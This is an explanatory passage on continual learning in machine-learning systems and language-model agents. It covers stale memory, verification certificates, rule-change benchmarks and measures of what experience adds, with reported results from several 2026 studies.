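Sometimes the owner of a system knows that old situations will continue, so average performance over them is the natural score. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied data from Bosch, where models forecast when machines need maintenance. Over five years, 25 product configurations entered production, and the earlier ones stayed in operation. The machines generate so much sensor data that keeping all of it and retraining repeatedly is often infeasible, so the models had to learn each new configuration without getting worse on the old ones.

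The study compared continual learning methods with ordinary fine-tuning, domain adaptation, online learning and a separate model for each configuration. The continual methods predicted better and reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to these alternatives. Fine-tuning on the newest configuration assumes that it will permanently replace the earlier ones, which was known to be false at Bosch.

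Even here, equal weights would be only an approximation, because some configurations run on more machines and a missed failure may be more serious in some than in others. The weights should also change when a configuration leaves production, and a factory can get that date from its production plan.

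## Language-model agents in environments that change without notice

The models at Bosch learned each new configuration by changing their weights. A language-model agent, which can call tools such as databases and apps, usually runs with fixed weights and adapts through the text in its input. That text may include the full history of its work, notes it wrote for itself, or stored records that a search program retrieves because they resemble the current task. The context window, the maximum length of the input, limits how much of this text the model can use at once.

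Suppose an agent orders stock for the café and has noted "200 bagels a day". In July it learns that 80 are enough. If it overwrites the note, it treats the change as permanent and has to relearn the old figure if the students return. If it keeps both notes without dates, they contradict each other. If it dates them, it can follow the newer note now and go back to the older one in October. After a few years, it could also see the cycle from the dates.

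A written note takes up almost no storage, but it can mislead the agent or crowd a more useful note out of the input. Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, conclude that keeping the weights fixed does not remove the stability–plasticity dilemma, because old and new experiences then compete for retrieval. In a programming example from *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), an agent that saves advice on repairing one kind of bug may later retrieve it for a different kind. The paper proposes controlling which advice the agent retrieves for each task, a remedy designed for agents that will meet the same families of tasks again.

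Rewriting notes can also erase the record of where a fact came from. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) reports that this often happens in systems that aggressively extract, merge or rewrite memories. The agent may then be unable to tell which of two conflicting facts is newer. When similar facts competed, a system with the full history in its input answered 82.1% of questions correctly, compared with 67.9% for simple retrieval.

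### A changed record and no signal

Even a note with a date on it is dangerous if the agent doesn't know it is out of date. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that repays a friend for dinner through a payment app. The user gives it a phone number. In the first session, the agent looks up the number in the contacts, finds the friend's payment account and stores it. Before the fourth session, the number passes to someone else. The agent retrieves its note, skips the lookup and pays a stranger. Better retrieval would not have helped, because the note accurately records what the agent once saw and matches the request exactly.

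To study such cases, Ren and Zhang built StaleWorld, a benchmark of 787 tasks in simulated apps for music, payments, messages, email, notes and files. An agent attempts each task in six episodes. Each episode starts with a clean copy of the databases, but the agent's memory carries over. The experiment has four kinds of condition, or arms.

- In the stable arm, the data stay the same throughout.
- In the drift arm, an edit to the database before episode 4 changes the correct answer or the correct target of an action.
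- In two noise arms, the edit changes unrelated records and leaves the answer alone.
- In the global arm, both kinds of edit happen together.

The agent receives only the task and the documentation for the apps, so nothing in its instructions indicates that an edit has taken place.

Agents with memory tend to improve with practice, so comparing their results before and after the edit would understate the harm. Ren and Zhang therefore subtract the change in the stable arm from the change in the drift arm. With ordinary retrieval, success on the 700 main tasks fell from 78.4% to 18.4% in the drift arm and rose from 78.6% to 83.4% in the stable arm. The estimated effect of the edit is therefore −60.0 − 4.8 = −64.8 percentage points.

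### Storing how an answer was derived

Ren and Zhang propose a memory that stores each answer with a certificate, a short list of the database queries the answer depended on and their results.

1. Check that the stored answer follows from the stored results.
2. Run the queries again.
3. If every result is the same, reuse the answer. Otherwise, solve the task from scratch.

For the dinner payment, the certificate records which contact and payment account belong to the phone number. For a question about the most-played song in a collection, it records which songs the collection contains and the play counts of the top three. The queries run without calling the language model.

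Checking is not always worthwhile. If a note is still valid with probability p, checking it costs less on average than always solving the task again when

cost of checking < p × (cost of solving − cost of reusing the answer).

If solving takes 100 units of work, reuse takes 10 and p is 0.9, checking is worthwhile if it takes less than 81. When a question depends on nearly every record, a check can take as much work as solving it again. The calculation resembles the one for storing rule A, but it uses the probability that the note is correct now instead of the probability of a later return.

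The table gives the results for the last three episodes of the 700 main tasks. Cost combines database calls, model calls and the amount of text processed. The last column counts actions on the wrong target, such as payments to a stranger, in 849 drift-arm episodes that required an action.

| Memory | Success, stable arm | Success, drift arm | Cost per success, drift arm | Wrong targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
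| None | 72.4% | 68.9% | 219 | 1 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 83.4% | 18.4% | 379 | 143 |
| Certificates | 80.7% | 70.6% | 163 | 1 |
| Perfect detection of outdated notes | 80.7% | 71.9% | 127 | 1 |

After the edit, an agent with ordinary retrieval did far worse than one with no memory. In all 1,260 later episodes where it had stored an answer that was now wrong, it submitted that answer again. In another experiment, 56 tasks shared one memory and each request was worded differently. Retrieval found the right note about 95% of the time, but the success rate after the edit was 25.6%, compared with 91.7% in the stable arm.

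Certificates detected all 537 outdated notes they were tested on in episode 4. In the noise arms, none of the 3,271 checks rejected a note that was still valid.

A simpler policy is to delete every note after a fixed time. Ren and Zhang compared this policy with certificates on 49 tasks over ten episodes, with edits at irregular times. When notes expired after two, three or four episodes, the success rate after relevant edits was 65.8% to 70.1%. An extended certificate memory, which also told the model what had changed and replayed actions that had worked before, reached 89.1%. While only unrelated records were changing, the two-episode limit led to about seven model calls per episode, compared with about one for certificates. Setting an expiry time requires guessing how often the environment changes, but an agent that can look up whether a note still holds can check it instead.

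If a song outside the top three suddenly becomes the most played, the short certificates miss the change because the recorded play counts stay the same. Ren and Zhang built 18 such cases, and the short certificates missed all of them. Scanning the whole collection caught all 18 but took about 28 database calls instead of 9.

The main results also depend on checks the researchers wrote by hand. For 87 tasks without such checks, the language model wrote its own. The agent succeeded on 55.9% of these tasks after the edit, barely more than the 55.2% for an agent without memory, although its cost per success was 23% lower. The model's checks missed 3 of 37 outdated certificates in episode 4. All the tests used simulated apps and two open-weight Qwen models, so they don't show how often other models would make the same mistakes.

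No arm of StaleWorld restores the old record after changing it, so StaleWorld tests whether an agent notices a change. An agent could do perfectly without judging whether the change was permanent. A certificate would give the same result whether the friend had lost the number for good or would get it back next month. If the friend did get it back, an agent that had deleted its first note would have to solve the task again. An agent that had kept both notes with their certificates could check each and reuse whichever was valid, without having to predict the return, though every extra note would require more checking.

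### Rules that the agent has to infer

Certificates work when the agent can look up the facts behind an answer. If no record contains the rule, the agent has to infer it from outcomes, as in the stream of rules A and B. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 256 episodes of this kind, set in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing.

An episode contains 96 cases in 12 batches of eight. Each case gives the values of eight fields, and the agent chooses one of four actions, ordered from the weakest intervention to the strongest. A hidden rule uses only three of the fields. It may add up their effects, require all or any of several conditions, or apply the fields in order of priority. Before each batch, the agent can invent up to 16 test cases and see how well every action would do on them. After batch 5, 6 or 7, the rule changes without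 notice. Another field replaces one of the three relevant fields, and the effect of a second field reverses.

By default, the benchmark removes completed cases from the agent's input but keeps the rewards and the results of the agent's own tests. The agent can therefore notice a change when its rewards fall or when an old test gives a different result.

Wang and colleagues score how well the agent recognizes the change by asking it which fields matter, and in which direction, just before the change and again at the end. The differences between the two reports form the agent's list of changes. The correct list always has three items: a field that stopped mattering, a field that started to matter and a field that reversed direction. The score for an episode is F1, which is twice the number of items the two lists share, divided by their combined length.

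In one factory episode, a rising trend in a production line's output at first called for a weaker intervention and later for a stronger one. The forecast of machine downtime also replaced the expected repair time as a relevant field. The model GPT-6 Sol identified the replacement, which counted as two correct items, but missed the reversal, so its F1 was 0.8. It missed the reversal although it had run two tests that differed only in the output trend, and their results indicated the new direction.

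Both reports were available in 2,037 episodes. In 36.3% of these, the agent gave exactly the same report before and after the change.

| Model | Identical reports | Average recognition score | Whole change identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 12.1% | 63.7% | 19.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 21.9% | 47.6% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 29.4% | 44.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29.6% | 13.8% | 0% |
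| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.3% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 44.3% | 10.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.2% | 25.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 65.6% | 10.0% | 0% |

The share of identical reports is, by itself, a poor measure of whether an agent noticed a change. Llama-3.1-8B changed its report in two thirds of episodes, but it never identified the whole change and its first report was almost never right, so many of its revisions were probably inconsistent answers. Conversely, an agent might notice that its rewards had dropped and still fail to work out why.

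The rewards are separate evidence that adapting was difficult. Wang and colleagues use a scale on which random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100. The average score of the six models that did clearly better than chance fell by 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. In the last two batches, each of these models still scored 7 to 19 points below its level before the change.

When Wang and colleagues required the agents to run tests before every batch, the average score hardly changed. Leaving completed cases in the input raised the average by 10.3 points across seven models. Qwen3.8-27B was the exception and lost 3.9 points. With the completed cases in its input, it almost stopped repeating old tests, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it relied on cases from before the change. The stronger models tended to recognise the change better in episodes where they repeated more of their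 earlier tests.

Each episode of AdaExploreBench has only one change, and the old rule never returns, even in a later episode. The benchmark therefore also tests whether an agent notices a change and adapts to it, but not whether it can judge if the change is permanent. An agent that deleted everything it knew about the old rule would lose only the parts that still held after the change.

### Measuring what experience adds

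A high score doesn't show that an agent has learned from experience, because a strong model may do well on every task without remembering earlier ones. It also matters whether the tasks have anything in common. In *AgentCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) built streams of coding, research and reasoning tasks in which later tasks could reuse solutions, evidence or working methods from earlier ones. They compared these with ordinary streams that did not guarantee such overlap.

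The ordinary streams barely distinguished the memory designs, while the controlled streams showed more clearly how well each design learned. Memory often helped little on ordinary streams and separate test tasks, and sometimes made results worse. Shu and colleagues also developed MemProbe, a memory that stores past interactions, general insights and skills, and filters out unreliable experiences. AgentCL controls whether earlier work is useful again, which is a different question from whether a changed environment will change back.

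Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measure the value of experience directly. They run the same system on the same problem with and without memory of the earlier problems, and call the difference in reward the gain. To compare tasks with different scales, they divide the average gain by the most that memory could have added:

normalised gain = (average with memory − average without) / (maximum − average without).

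If a system averages 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its normalised gain is 25%.

The benchmark has six tasks, most of which pass through several variants, such as a database before and after a reorganisation. Asawa and colleagues split the normalised gain into stability, the part from the first problem of each variant, when the agent has only earlier experience to rely on, and plasticity, the part from all the other problems, after some feedback from the current variant. Stability therefore usually measures how much old knowledge helps in a new situation, and it measures memory of an old situation only if that situation comes back.

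The table gives the average results for some of the systems.

| What the agent keeps | Model | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| One long conversation, shortened when necessary (Claude Code) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| Extracted facts, with the ten most relevant retrieved (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.4 |
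| Its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.5 |
| A playbook of lessons (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| Its own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.3 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. The evidence is good against notes and playbooks but weaker against Mem0, which gained as much as the full history when both used the same model. The best design also varied by task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its own notes had the largest gain in forecasting furniture sales, while Claude Code had the largest gain on the database task. Each task had at most 120 problems, and in longer use a full history would eventually outgrow the context window.

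One agent overreacted to recent feedback when forecasting sales of a bed in New York. After an overall score of 0.945, it decided that it had overestimated demand and forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. After the next score, 0.936, it decided that it had underestimated demand and forecast growth from 321 to 580 within four years. In Muth's terms, it treated almost all of each surprise as a lasting change.

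*Continual Learning Bench* tested models from early 2026. A newer benchmark, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), also found considerable room for improvement. It has 120 series of five related assignments from 89 professional roles, and knowledge from one assignment is useful in the next. The best of 17 combinations of model and agent software completed 47.67% of the assignments. Detailed feedback and a second attempt raised the completion rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

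### When the old situation does come back

*Continual Learning Bench* reorganises a database halfway through 40 questions, renaming a table, splitting a date column and adding a column of updated prices beside the old one. The database never returns to its old form, so an agent can safely discard whatever the reorganisation has made obsolete.

In the radio task, an agent receives 90 scans of a radio band and has to report which channels have transmitters. Transmitters fall silent for long periods and then resume, but the scoring counts them as present throughout. The agent should therefore never delete a transmitter it has correctly identified, however long the silence lasts.

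Only the poker task returns to an earlier regime after a different one. The agent plays 120 hands against three opponents with fixed strategies. The first opponent calls every bet and plays hands 1 to 20. The second is aggressive and plays hands 21 to 50. The first then returns for hands 51 to 60, the third, who folds without a strong hand, plays hands 61 to 95, and the second returns for hands 96 to 120. An agent that had kept its notes on the first two opponents could use them again.

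Memory helped little in this task and sometimes did serious harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) without memory, but only 115 when it kept notes. Claude Code won about 59 more big blinds with memory than without it, but the margin of error is wide. These totals cover all 120 hands, so they do not measure how much the agents remembered about returning opponents. The stability score cannot isolate this either, because only two of the hands are the first against a returning opponent.

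Even in the poker task, the agent never has to predict whether an opponent will come back, because it can keep every note and check which one fits the current play. A fixed policy is enough for each kind of change in the benchmark. The agent can discard old information in the database task and keep it in the radio and poker tasks. To test judgement about permanence, a benchmark would need to mix changes that reverse with changes that do not, give the agent some evidence for telling them apart, and penalize both unnecessary storage and premature deletion.
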